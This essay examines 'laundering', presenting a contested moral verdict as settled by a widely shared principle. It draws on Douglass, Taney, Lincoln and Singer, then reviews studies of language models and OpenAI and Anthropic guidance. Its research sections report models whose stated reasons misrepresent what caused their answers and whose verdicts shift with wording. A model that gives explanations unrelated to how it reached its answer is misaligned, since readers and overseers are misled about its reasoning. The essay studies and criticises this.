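Moral reformers have often taken a principle that nearly everyone accepted and applied it where most people did not. A rule against presenting disputed verdicts as settled by such principles might therefore seem to protect whatever people currently believe. In the 1850s, a model that could never tell users that something they approved of violated their own principles would have been no help to abolitionists. How serious this objection is depends on how abolitionists argued.

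### Frederick Douglass in Rochester

On 5 July 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, spoke to between five and six hundred people in Rochester, New York. A minister had just read them the Declaration of Independence, which proclaims that all men are created equal and have an unalienable right to liberty. Douglass, in *What to the Slave is the Fourth of July?*, asks whether his listeners want him to argue that a man is entitled to liberty and owns his own body. "You have already declared it," he tells them. His argument runs:

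- Principle: every man is entitled to liberty.
- Bridging premise: an enslaved person is a man (that is, a human being).
- Verdict: an enslaved person is entitled to liberty, so slavery is wrong.

Douglass says "Nobody doubts it" of the premise that the slave is a man, yet he goes on to defend it at some length. That remark, and his statement that "where all is plain there is nothing to be argued", make the speech look at first as if it presents a disputed verdict as settled.

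Douglass argues that slaveholders concede in their own laws that the slave is a man. Virginia had 72 crimes punishable by death for a Black person, and only two of them were punishable by death for a white person. A legislature that threatens someone with death for breaking a law assumes that he can understand it and choose whether to obey. Southern states also punished anyone who taught a slave to read, and no state had such a law about "the beasts of the field". The speech's modern editors think Douglass probably took the Virginia figures from a book by the abolitionist Theodore Weld. A Virginian who distrusted Weld could have looked up the statutes, and the argument holds if they contained even one such crime.

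The laws show that slaveholders were inconsistent, but not that the premise is true. A slaveholder could in theory have become consistent by no longer holding slaves responsible for anything. Douglass's other evidence matters because it doesn't depend on what slaveholders believed. He points out that Black Americans were building ships, keeping accounts, editing newspapers, digging gold in California, raising families and worshipping the Christian God.

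The word "man" could have shifted in meaning, as "discrimination" can, from a member of the species in the premise to a holder of rights in the principle. The criminal laws help to connect the two meanings because they presuppose that enslaved people can follow rules and answer for their choices. This ability is one of the usual reasons for thinking that people, unlike cattle, are entitled to liberty.

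Someone could still accept that the slave is a man and claim an exception to the principle. Douglass answers that every man alive knows slavery "is wrong for him", so a defender has to explain why the exception covers other people and never himself. He also notes that the United States treated the foreign slave trade as piracy and kept a naval squadron off Africa to stop it, while dealers who marched people in chains from the Potomac to New Orleans were considered honourable. A defender might have replied that the foreign trade enslaved free people, whereas the domestic trade only moved people already enslaved. That distinction would have made little difference to the thirteen-year-old girl Douglass describes, whom a dealer has taken from her mother.

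On religion he denounces more than he argues. He first answers clergymen who taught that God had established slavery by saying that what is inhuman cannot be divine, and that the time for such argument is past. Later he attacks the American churches at length and quotes the Bible against them, including Isaiah's rebuke to worshippers whose hands are full of blood. A devout reader who thought the Bible permitted slavery might still have wanted him to say more about the passages that slaveholders cited.

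"Nobody doubts it" was also untrue, at least as a description of what people said. Two years later, in *The Claims of the Negro, Ethnologically Considered*, Douglass called the same premise "fiercely opposed" and cited a Richmond journal that based its whole defence of slavery on denying it. The journal's passage, as reprinted in Teaching Tolerance's text of the speech, describes declaring Black people "destitute of these powers" and binding them by law. That rather supports Douglass's 1852 claim, since nobody would need to declare this of an animal. Perhaps he meant in 1852 that slaveholders' conduct showed no doubt, whatever they wrote. In 1854, though, he took the denial seriously and argued from abilities that set human beings apart, such as speech and laughter.

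An argument is sound if its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true. Douglass's argument is sound, but he could have reached the same true verdict by presenting it as settled by a shared principle. Suppose he had said only, "Everyone is entitled to liberty, so slavery is wrong, and no one seriously disputes that." A Virginian could have agreed about liberty without changing his mind about slavery. In the actual speech, Douglass identified the premise the Virginian would have to deny and pointed out that Virginia's own laws took it for granted.

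### Taney's reading of the Declaration

Five years later Chief Justice Roger Taney started from the same Declaration and reached the opposite conclusion. Dred Scott had sued for his freedom because the army surgeon who held him as a slave had taken him to live in free territory. According to House Divided's *Dred Scott Case (1857)*, the Supreme Court ruled against him seven to two in March 1857. Taney's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dred Scott v. Sandford* held that Black people whose ancestors were brought to the country as slaves could not be U.S. citizens, even if free, and so could not sue in federal court as citizens.

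Taney admitted that the words "all men are created equal" "would seem to embrace the whole human family", but he thought it "too clear for dispute" that the signers had not meant to include the people they enslaved. If they had, their conduct would have been "utterly and flagrantly inconsistent with the principles they asserted", and he considered them too honourable for that.

Douglass and Taney agreed that if the Declaration's principle covered Black people, it condemned slavery. Douglass accepted that it did and condemned slavery. Taney assumed that the signers were consistent, so he concluded that their principle was narrower than it sounds. Taney's inference is valid, but it requires the premise that honourable people never violate a principle while asserting it. Thomas Jefferson, who drafted the Declaration and owned slaves, is a counterexample. Writing about slavery in the 1780s, he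 said that he trembled for his country when he reflected that God is just.

Taney said it was not the court's business to decide whether the laws on slavery were just. Much of his opinion instead reports what people used to believe. When the country was founded, he wrote, white people throughout the civilised world regarded Black inferiority as a moral and political "axiom" that nobody thought of questioning. He cited colonial statutes as evidence. A Massachusetts law of 1705 ordered a severe whipping for any Black person who struck a white Christian. Under a Maryland law of 1717, a free Black person who married a white person became a slave for life.

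Although these statutes are good evidence of contempt, they do little to show that everyone shared it, because legislatures seldom ban marriages that no one wants. They also support Douglass's premise, since no colony passed laws about whom animals could marry. Taney acknowledged that several northern states had ended slavery or begun to end it by the time of the Constitution, but he attributed this to climate and profit rather than to any change of opinion.

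### Lincoln's reply

Abraham Lincoln, then a lawyer and Republican politician in Illinois, answered Taney in a speech on 26 June 1857, printed in the *Collected Works of Abraham Lincoln* (1953). He first disputed Taney's account of the history, citing Justice Curtis's dissent. Curtis had shown that free Black men could vote in five of the thirteen original states, so some of them had probably voted on whether to adopt the Constitution. Lincoln added that two of those states had since taken the vote away and a third had greatly restricted it.

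Lincoln then attacked the inference that "all men" excluded Black people because the signers had not made them equal to white people. The signers had not made all white people equal to one another either, and nobody concluded that "all men" excluded white people. Lincoln thought the signers were declaring a right that they had no power to enforce at once. He took them to mean it as "a standard maxim for free society", which people would keep working towards without ever fully attaining it. If that is what a moral principle is for, we should expect the people who proclaim it to fall short of it, and their failure is no reason to narrow it.

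Lincoln was also answering Senator Stephen Douglas, who had claimed that the Declaration meant only that British subjects in America were equal to British subjects in Britain. Lincoln pointed out that this left out the French and the Germans as well. He then rewrote the Declaration's sentence to match Douglas's reading, changing "all men" to "all British subjects who were on this continent eighty-one years ago", and asked his audience whether they were willing to celebrate that on the Fourth of July. This is Richardson's method of specifying a principle, used against an opponent. Writing out the narrower principle makes it obvious that the crowds who cheered the original had never agreed to it.

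Lincoln applied the principle less widely than many of his admirers would like. He thought a Black woman had the same right as anyone to eat the bread she earned, but he said that in some respects she "certainly is not my equal". He wanted to keep the races apart and hoped to resettle Black Americans in Africa. He was right to defend equality against Taney, but most people would now say that these views violate the same principle.

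Lincoln's speech made a claim about past agreement as sweeping as Taney's. He said that in the founders' time the Declaration was "held sacred by all, and thought to include all", while Taney had written that no one then thought it included Black people. Probably neither was right. But Lincoln's case against slavery doesn't depend on the founders having been unanimous, because a reader can assess his reasons without knowing how many people shared them in 1776.

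### Arguing that a verdict follows, and reporting that people agree

Whether a verdict follows from a principle is a separate question from whether people agree on the verdict. A critic can refute an argument for the verdict by finding a false premise or a gap in the reasoning, but to refute a report of agreement, the critic has to find informed people who disagree in good faith. An answer can be right about the argument and wrong about the agreement. A laundered answer is faulty because it presents the verdict as agreed on when its only support is that people agree on the principle.

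Peter Singer kept the two apart in *Famine, affluence, and morality* (1972), which he wrote while some nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. A *Study Guide* to the essay sets out his argument in four premises, which say roughly this:

- Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are very bad.
- People can prevent some of it by giving to effective charities instead of buying things for themselves.
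- Many of the things they buy are morally insignificant.
- If people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, they ought to do it.

It follows that it is wrong to buy new clothes to look well dressed when the money could save someone from starving. Singer supports the last premise with the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Anyone walking past ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes.

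Like a laundered argument, Singer's starts from a principle that hardly anyone would deny and ends with a verdict that most people reject. But Singer warns readers that the principle's "uncontroversial appearance" is "deceptive", because acting on it would transform their lives. He explains that it applies however far away the victims are and however many other people could help, and he defends both features. For example, he considers someone who reasons that £5 from everybody would be enough and that he has no reason to give more than others, so he need give only £5. That conclusion would follow if everybody gave £5, but they don't.

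Singer also accurately reports that most people do not condemn someone who spends money on luxuries instead of famine relief. He replies that how people judge "has nothing to do with the validity of my conclusion". He asks them to change their minds, as some have, and never claims that they already agree with him. According to Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, which reprints the essay, 11,189 people have taken the organisation's pledge to give away 10 per cent of their income.

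His openness also helps his critics. In *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015), the philosopher Travis Timmerman agrees that people ought to save the child in the pond but denies that this justifies Singer's general principle. Saving one child requires a single sacrifice, but someone who follows the principle, as Oxford University Press summarises the objection, has to pull children out of ponds constantly and give up anything in her life that matters less than a child's life. If each rescue ruined £100 worth of clothes and she came across a drowning child every week for 50 years, she would spend £260,000. Timmerman argues that common-sense morality, which was supposed to support the principle, would let her stop at some point and so shows that the principle is false.

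Singer could answer that the last child has as strong a claim as the first. He could also use the weaker version of the principle listed above, which lets a person stop helping to protect something morally significant, such as her own plans for her life. But that version demands much less than the principle seemed to, unless he can show that such plans aren't morally significant. Koltonski says the dominant reply is a related one, that a person's entitlement to live her own life limits her duty to give aid. Singer's readers can see why the verdict on luxuries remains contested.

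### What a poll would have found in 1852

The presidential election of November 1852 gives a rough idea of what an opinion poll would have found at the time. Both main parties had promised to stand by the Compromise of 1850, which included a harsh law for recapturing people who had escaped from slavery. Together they won about 95 per cent of the vote. The Free Soil party, which condemned slavery outright, won about 5 per cent. People vote for many reasons, and plenty of those who supported the main parties disliked slavery, but a poll would still have shown that Douglass's verdict was contested at best.

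A survey of voters would also have missed the people who knew most about slavery, since it measures agreement only among its respondents. More than three million Americans, about one in seven, were enslaved. State laws kept many of them from learning to read, and the 1850 law barred anyone accused of being a fugitive from testifying at the hearing. Many defenders of slavery had a great deal of money invested in it. Lincoln remarked that nobody can read even the plainest print through a gold eagle, a ten-dollar coin. A survey of voters was therefore a bad way to test whether informed people disagreed in good faith.

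But slavery does seem to have been a contested question. Some of its defenders were learned and apparently sincere, and almost any side in a moral dispute can accuse its opponents of ignorance or self-interest. A model trained on the books and newspapers of 1852 would probably have classed the question as contested even though slavery was wrong, and it is not obvious that the model would have been misapplying the test.

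The rule against laundering would not have stopped the model from stating that verdict. This constructed reply would have complied with it:

> Slavery is wrong. Americans say that every man is entitled to liberty, and the slave states treat enslaved people as men whenever they put one on trial. Many judges and clergymen disagree, but they have yet to explain why a person can be responsible enough to be hanged for a crime but not to be free.

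The reply takes a side, states its premise and acknowledges the disagreement. The rule forbids only claiming an agreement that did not exist. A model today can drop the last sentence because slavery is now a settled question, and OpenAI's Model Spec treats it as one. Informed people no longer dispute Douglass's conclusion, though his argument is no stronger than it was in 1852.

A stricter rule, barring models from taking sides on any contested question, would have ruled this reply out. The user would have got a summary of both positions, which in 1852 would have been a real moral loss. Whether a company should accept that loss is a separate question from laundering, and the answer depends partly on who trains the models. A company in Charleston, South Carolina, would have had slaveowners as customers, and its model might have generated replies claiming that property is sacred and that no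 reasonable person wanted abolition. Letting models present contested verdicts as settled would have helped that company at least as much as it helped Douglass. Douglass lost less than the company would have by having to state his premises, because he had evidence for them.

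## Experiments on whether the principles models cite produce their verdicts

A model can open an answer with a principle that played no part in producing its verdict. For example, a model might call kidney sales wrong whether or not it considered them exploitative, and mention exploitation only because exploitation usually comes up in such answers. Arguing with the model about exploitation would then not change its verdict.

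Decoration and laundering are separate faults. A reader can find the gap in a laundered argument without knowing what caused the verdict. And Douglass probably hated slavery long before he worked out his argument against it, but that doesn't make the argument any worse. Decoration does make laundering more likely, because a model that reaches its verdict in some other way can add a widely accepted principle to almost any verdict, whether or not the principle supports it.

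Research outside ethics gives some reason to doubt that the principles models cite produce their verdicts. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which models explained their answers fluently but misrepresented what had caused them. Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in newer models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

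### Arguing for both sides on request

If the principles a model cites don't produce its verdicts, it should be able to cite principles for opposite verdicts. In *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content*, Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) asked eight models both to criticise and to defend the same sexist statements, and all eight could do it. The criticisms drew on care and equality, and the defences on traditional values and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they have earned. Hardly anyone rejects any of these values outright, so a model can cite widely accepted principles for either verdict. But the researchers had asked for both sides, so the result doesn't rule out that principles affect the verdict a model gives when it isn't told which side to argue.

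Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) tested on a much larger scale whether models keep to one position in *VAL-Bench*. They used a model to turn Wikipedia's accounts of controversies into 114,745 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why "you believe" that sweatshops harm workers overall, and the second asks why you believe they are a necessary and even beneficial part of economic development. Another model rated how far the two replies agreed, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, counting two refusals as full agreement and a single refusal as 50.

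| Model | Consistency score | Refused one prompt | Refused both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 57.4 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (no post-training) | 7.4 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation to refusals, but refusals don't explain why the Claude models did better than GPT-5. Haiku's double refusals contribute 15.1 points to its score and its single refusals 15.2. The 54.5 per cent of pairs without a refusal contribute the remaining 38.5 points, so they average about 71. The same calculation gives Sonnet about 69. In 15 per cent of pairs, though, Sonnet answered both prompts by saying it lacked information, and the rating model may have counted that as agreement.

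A low score is not clear evidence that the principles a model cites don't produce its verdicts. The prompts take a position for granted, so a model that writes both essays may be doing what the user asked, as it would for someone practising for a debate.

A high score also doesn't show that the cited principle produced the verdict. In the researchers' example of a consistent pair, one reply condemns sweatshops for "systemic exploitation" and the other calls them "exploitative conditions that violate fundamental human rights". Defenders of sweatshops argue that the jobs are better than the workers' alternatives and therefore not exploitative in the sense that matters. A model could appeal to a widely accepted principle to present the same disputed verdict as settled in both replies, and still get full marks.

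### Principled language and ordinary choices

If a model stated a principle and then decided against it, that would be a better sign that the principle does not produce its verdicts. A 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues, *Are large language models moral hypocrites?*, found hypocrisy that *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* summarises as "gaps between abstract principles and concrete judgments". Researchers in this field often use a questionnaire about general moral concerns and a set of short scenes in which someone does something wrong. A model would show such a gap if it rated loyalty as unimportant in general and then harshly condemned an employee for joining a rival firm.

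Such a gap does not necessarily mean that a model's principles are insincere or have no effect on its verdicts, because the model may be allowing for exceptions, as the voters in Ann Arbor and Tallahassee probably were. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research on psychological tests of models, reports that other studies also found low moral consistency. For example, models did well on a test of moral development but much worse when researchers changed its language or wording.

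Kasat and colleagues also studied moral development, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory. Kohlberg asked people about dilemmas such as that of Heinz, whose wife will die without a drug he can't afford but could steal. He then sorted their reasons into six stages. The table gives an example reason for each stage, with the share of models' answers and the approximate share of people's answers that Kasat and colleagues report.

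| Stage | Example of a reason | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heinz could go to prison. | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | Heinz would be lonely without her. | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | A good husband would do it. | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | The law forbids theft. | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Laws exist to protect rights, including the right to life. | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Human dignity comes before property, whoever is involved. | 31% | 5% |

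The researchers gave 13 models six dilemmas, with three versions of the instructions, and collected more than 600 answers. AI judges assigned each answer to a stage. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five. Asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no statistically significant difference.

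Kasat and colleagues go too far in concluding that models give "logically indistinguishable responses" to different problems. An answer about a right to food and an answer about a doctor's duty to tell the truth could both count as Stage 5 and have little else in common. The result still matters for laundering, because the language of Stages 5 and 6 consists largely of principles nobody rejects, such as respect for human dignity. A model that uses this language by default will often begin with a principle that sounds settled.

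Some models argued at Stage 5 or 6 but chose actions that fitted Stage 3 or 4 better, a mismatch the researchers call moral decoupling. This finding comes closest to showing that the principles models cite don't produce their verdicts. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B. Across all 13 models, reasons and choices were fairly closely associated, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

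But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend either choice in the Heinz dilemma at any stage. Someone at Stage 5 might think Heinz should respect laws made by a fair process. Assigning a stage to the choice itself therefore requires a bridging premise about which choice each kind of reason supports, and informed people could reject that premise.

### Why "moral ventriloquism" is an inference

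Kasat and colleagues suggest that post-training taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners without teaching them to reason. They call this moral ventriloquism and describe the claim as "a correlational inference, not a proven causal claim". Their experiment compared finished models that differ in many ways. To show that post-training was the cause, someone would have to train copies of one model with and without the moral part of post-training.

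As a partial substitute, the researchers point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that presumably had less moral training. It used a narrower moral vocabulary, as their explanation predicts. They also say it scored at lower stages than comparable general models, but its average of 5.33 is above the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general model of about the same size.

Scores based on Kohlberg's stages are also hard to interpret, because companies train models to respect rights and avoid harm, which is roughly what the highest stages describe. A high score may therefore show only that the training worked, and the researchers acknowledge that their reading could be circular. The AI judges had similar training and may also favor such language. Children reach the stages in order over many years, but a model learns from millions of books at once, including a good deal of philosophy, so skipping the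 lower stages does not count against it.

### The same verdict on different grounds

People and models can agree on a verdict and still disagree about the reason for it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) used 500 short cases from the older ETHICS test set, 100 for each of five tasks. Seven models and three people from a pool of five judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88 to 89 per cent of the cases, and four open models did so on 79 to 86 per cent.

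The models' reasons differ most from the annotators' in the task about duties and excuses. One person reminds another of a duty, and the other gives an excuse. The judge decides whether the excuse is reasonable, then picks a main reason from four options: "impossible to fulfil", "irrelevant", "morally right" and "morally wrong". The three leading models picked "morally wrong" 57.0 per cent of the time and the open models 55.8 per cent. The annotators most often picked "irrelevant", at 37.9 per cent.

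The leading models picked "morally wrong" 57.0 per cent of the time. The annotators' favourite was a different option, which they picked 37.9 per cent of the time, so they can't have picked "morally wrong" more often than that. The models therefore picked it at least 19 percentage points more often than people did.

In one case, the duty is to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver's excuse is "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it irrelevant, while all the models marked it morally wrong. Stealing a car is wrong, but that has no bearing on whether the driver owes the toll. The models named the most obvious wrong in the story. This resembles laundering in that an uncontested moral judgment replaces the premise the verdict needs. The substitution did no harm here because the verdict was correct and uncontested.

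The label may also have confused the models. "Morally wrong" could describe the theft, the excuse or the refusal to pay, and the instructions had to specify which. Even the annotators agreed with one another on the label only 63 per cent of the time, and with a model 54 per cent of the time.

For some cases the annotators and models also chose from ten moral principles, which the researchers adapted from Ross's list of duties. In the task about excuses, the annotators cited promise-keeping most often, in 26.9 per cent of their choices. The models cited it much less often and favoured harm, respect and justice. The models' preferred principles are easier to attach to a verdict without argument, because almost any wrong can count as disrespectful, whereas a reader can check whether someone made a promise.

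All five annotators had a broadly Central European background, and the models received only one version of the instructions. Machidon and colleagues also note that they compared the reasons models give, which may not be what caused the verdicts.

### Changing the wording but keeping the case

If a principle produces a verdict, the verdict should change when the principle no longer applies and stay the same when only the wording changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested the second prediction using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. Four models from 2024 and 2025 gave a verdict on each post and explained it in a paragraph. The researchers then changed the post or the instructions and asked again.

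| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same question repeated) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark suggesting who was to blame | 10.8% |
| The same story in a different narrative voice | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| The same instructions in a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

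The last three rows come from 100 posts that the researchers chose so that each of four verdicts was equally common. This sample has a larger share of cases where nobody or everybody was at fault, the verdicts that change most easily, so these rows aren't strictly comparable with those above. For the last row, another model sorted free-form advice into verdicts, and two people doing the same task agreed only 66 per cent of the time.

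A model writes one word at a time, so its explanation can influence its verdict only if the explanation comes first. Changing the order of the two changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts, but moving the instructions to a separate message, which adds no reasoning, changed almost as many. The effect of order therefore doesn't establish that written reasons matter, since perhaps models react to any change of format.

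In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea even though caffeine makes her very anxious. Three of the four models thought nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. DeepSeek V3 explained that he should have respected her autonomy. His confidence might reflect on his character, but it doesn't affect whether questioning her decision respected her autonomy. If that principle had produced the verdict, it should have produced the same verdict with the original wording.

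van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the explanations are "verdict-conditioned rationalizations", partly because they change along with the verdicts. This is probably right when the verdict comes first. But explanations and verdicts would also change together if the explanations caused the verdicts, so the pattern doesn't settle the matter by itself.

The researchers also counted confident words such as "clearly" and "obviously" and subtracted tentative ones such as "perhaps". Retelling a story in the third person raised this net count by 0.082 per 100 words, which they call a substantial shift. That is about one extra confident word in every 1,200, which few readers would notice. Whole sentences, such as a remark that something isn't a matter of opinion, may do more to make an answer sound settled.

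Four models that reason at length before answering had the same problem, changing 19.4 per cent of their verdicts in a larger sample of 1,200 stories. When such models checked their own reasoning under all three sets of instructions, their verdicts agreed only 37.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent when they never checked. The models checked more often on the hard cases, so this difference doesn't mean that checking made their verdicts less consistent.

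### Moral concepts inside a model

Some evidence suggests that moral concepts inside a model affect its verdicts. *Tracing Moral Foundations* examines the numbers that 14 models compute as they read. For example, the researchers averaged these numbers for stories about cruelty and for stories about other wrongs, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that represents care in the model's calculations. When they added this direction to the calculations as the model answered a question, its moral judgments shifted in the way they had predicted.

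So at least some moral concepts have effects inside a model, and its moral language is not entirely empty. But the experiment doesn't show that the principle cited in a particular answer produced the verdict. The concept of harm could produce a verdict that the model then justifies by fairness. Researchers could test this by weakening the model's internal direction for the principle it cites and checking whether the verdict changes.

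### What moral advice does to readers

A verdict can influence the person who reads it, whatever caused the verdict. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Each participant saw one of these replies and then a version of the trolley problem.

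People tended to follow the advice they had read. On whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley, most people sided with whichever answer the advice gave. It made almost no difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". Yet 80 per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

The study may have exaggerated the effect through its selection of people. Of 1,851 recruits, the researchers analysed only the 767 who correctly remembered both the advice and its source, and these people may have been more impressed by the advice than the rest. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two follow-up studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but it didn't influence every decision, and decisions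 based on negative emotions were especially resistant.

Newer models are persuasive even compared with professionals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

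The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. An AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. A confident tone doesn't explain the advantage, because the models used fewer emphatic words than people did, though they also used fewer hedges.

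Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The participants were paid volunteers, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, much longer than many conversations outside a study.

These results don't show that laundered answers are persuasive, because the models in this study persuaded people by supplying many facts, and the constructed reply about kidneys contains one principle and hardly any facts. Worryingly, though, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. A laundered answer falsely implies that informed people no longer disagree, and readers may be no better at noticing that this is false.

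### Testing the principle by itself

None of these experiments varies the principle while keeping everything else the same. Krügel and colleagues gave every participant a reply that included an argument, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the argument added to the recommendation alone. Hackenburg and colleagues compared whole conversations. The studies of models changed the wording, the format or the side the model had to argue for, but not whether the cited principle applied.

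An experiment on models could do that with the question about kidneys. Suppose a model replies that buying a kidney from someone who needs the money is wrong because it exploits people in poverty. The tester would then take three further measurements, each in at least 100 new conversations:

1. Make the seller a millionaire who wants to give the money to an animal shelter. The principle about poverty no longer applies, so a verdict that depends on it should change.
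2. Change the seller's home town instead. Any change in the verdict here is noise.
3. Restore the original seller, but write the first sentence of the model's reply. It could state the principle about exploitation, the principle that adults may decide about their own bodies, or a neutral fact about kidneys. If the verdict depends on which sentence comes first, then a principle can influence it once it is on the page.

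A model might still condemn a millionaire's sale of a kidney, but now on the grounds that nobody should sell parts of the body. That would suggest that the principle it cited first did not produce its verdict, although a sincere opponent of kidney sales could hold both principles. The tester should therefore ask the model beforehand to list all its reasons. A reason that appears only after the previous one has failed is more suspicious than one listed at the start.

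Readers need a separate experiment, in which every reply gives the same verdict. These constructed replies show one way to do it:

| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Buying a kidney from someone who needs the money is wrong. |
| Verdict, presented as settled | Buying a kidney from someone who needs the money is wrong, and that isn't a matter of opinion. |
| Principle and verdict | Exploiting people in poverty is wrong, so buying a kidney from someone who needs the money is wrong. |
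| Principle and verdict, presented as settled | Exploiting people in poverty is wrong, and that isn't a matter of opinion, so buying a kidney from someone who needs the money is wrong. |
| Principle, premise and verdict | Exploiting people in poverty is wrong. Paying a poor person for a kidney exploits them, though some ethicists disagree, so it is wrong. |

The experimenters would add neutral facts about kidneys to make all five replies the same length, so that the amount of information couldn't explain the results. Each participant would read one reply, say how far they agree with the verdict, estimate what percentage of ethicists agree with it, and name the claim an opponent would be most likely to reject. If laundering works as its name suggests, readers of the fourth reply should give higher estimates than readers of the second, and they should be less likely than readers of the fifth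 to name the disputed claim correctly.

If estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the experiment would need about 565 people per version, or about 2,800 in all, to detect a difference of 5 points between two versions with 80 per cent probability (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² ÷ 5² ≈ 565). A second set of replies should defend kidney sales from the principle that adults may decide about their own bodies, because an effect that appeared for only one of the two verdicts might come from what the participants already believed about selling kidneys.

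## How OpenAI and Anthropic tell models which moral questions are settled

A company that wants its model to stay neutral on disputed moral questions has to give the model some way to recognise them. OpenAI and Anthropic do this differently in the documents they publish about how their models should behave.

The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the previous edition in philosophy and in practice. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed advice on style but kept the instruction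 to approach questions objectively. The more specific rules on moral questions discussed below come from the 2025 editions.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, written mostly by Amanda Askell, dates from 21 January 2026. Anthropic expects to keep revising it and warns that parts may turn out to be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory".

### OpenAI's exceptions to neutrality

OpenAI wants its models to stay neutral on disputed questions, such as whether to legalise euthanasia, and to describe the relevant laws and the range of views. But a model should say clearly that fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong. It should also avoid false neutrality when a question has no moral ambiguity. The misgendering example is based on this rule.

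These exceptions prevent the reverse of laundering, in which a model presents a settled verdict as contested. A model that gave both sides on slavery would mislead users about what informed people think, as the constructed reply about kidneys did.

Users and developers can ask for a particular point of view, but Infobae reports that the model must not infer such a preference from what it thinks the person wants to hear. OpenAI (2025) similarly says that only an explicit instruction can override a "user-level" default, while context is enough to override a default it calls a "guideline". For example, asking a model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

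Suppose ChatGPT remembers that one user volunteers for an anti-abortion charity and another escorts patients into an abortion clinic. If this context could override neutrality, the model might tell each user that the abortion question is settled in their favour. Neither would have asked for a one-sided answer, and both would probably find it too obvious to question.

### Deciding what counts as a rights violation

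The exception for human rights violations can bring laundering back. Here are two constructed replies to a user who asks whether abortion is wrong:

> Yes. Abortion kills a human being who has done nothing to deserve it, and that violates the most basic human right there is. Human rights aren't up for debate.

> No, but banning it is. A ban makes women stay pregnant against their will, which violates their most basic rights over their own bodies, and human rights aren't up for debate.

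A model could generate either reply while apparently following OpenAI's instructions. Written out, the two arguments share a principle:

- Principle: fundamental human rights violations are wrong.
- Bridging premise: abortion is such a violation (first reply), or banning abortion is (second reply).
- Verdict: abortion is wrong, or banning it is.

OpenAI provides the principle, but the model has to add the premise that connects that principle to a verdict. The two sides disagree about that premise, so the model can't apply the exception without taking a side.

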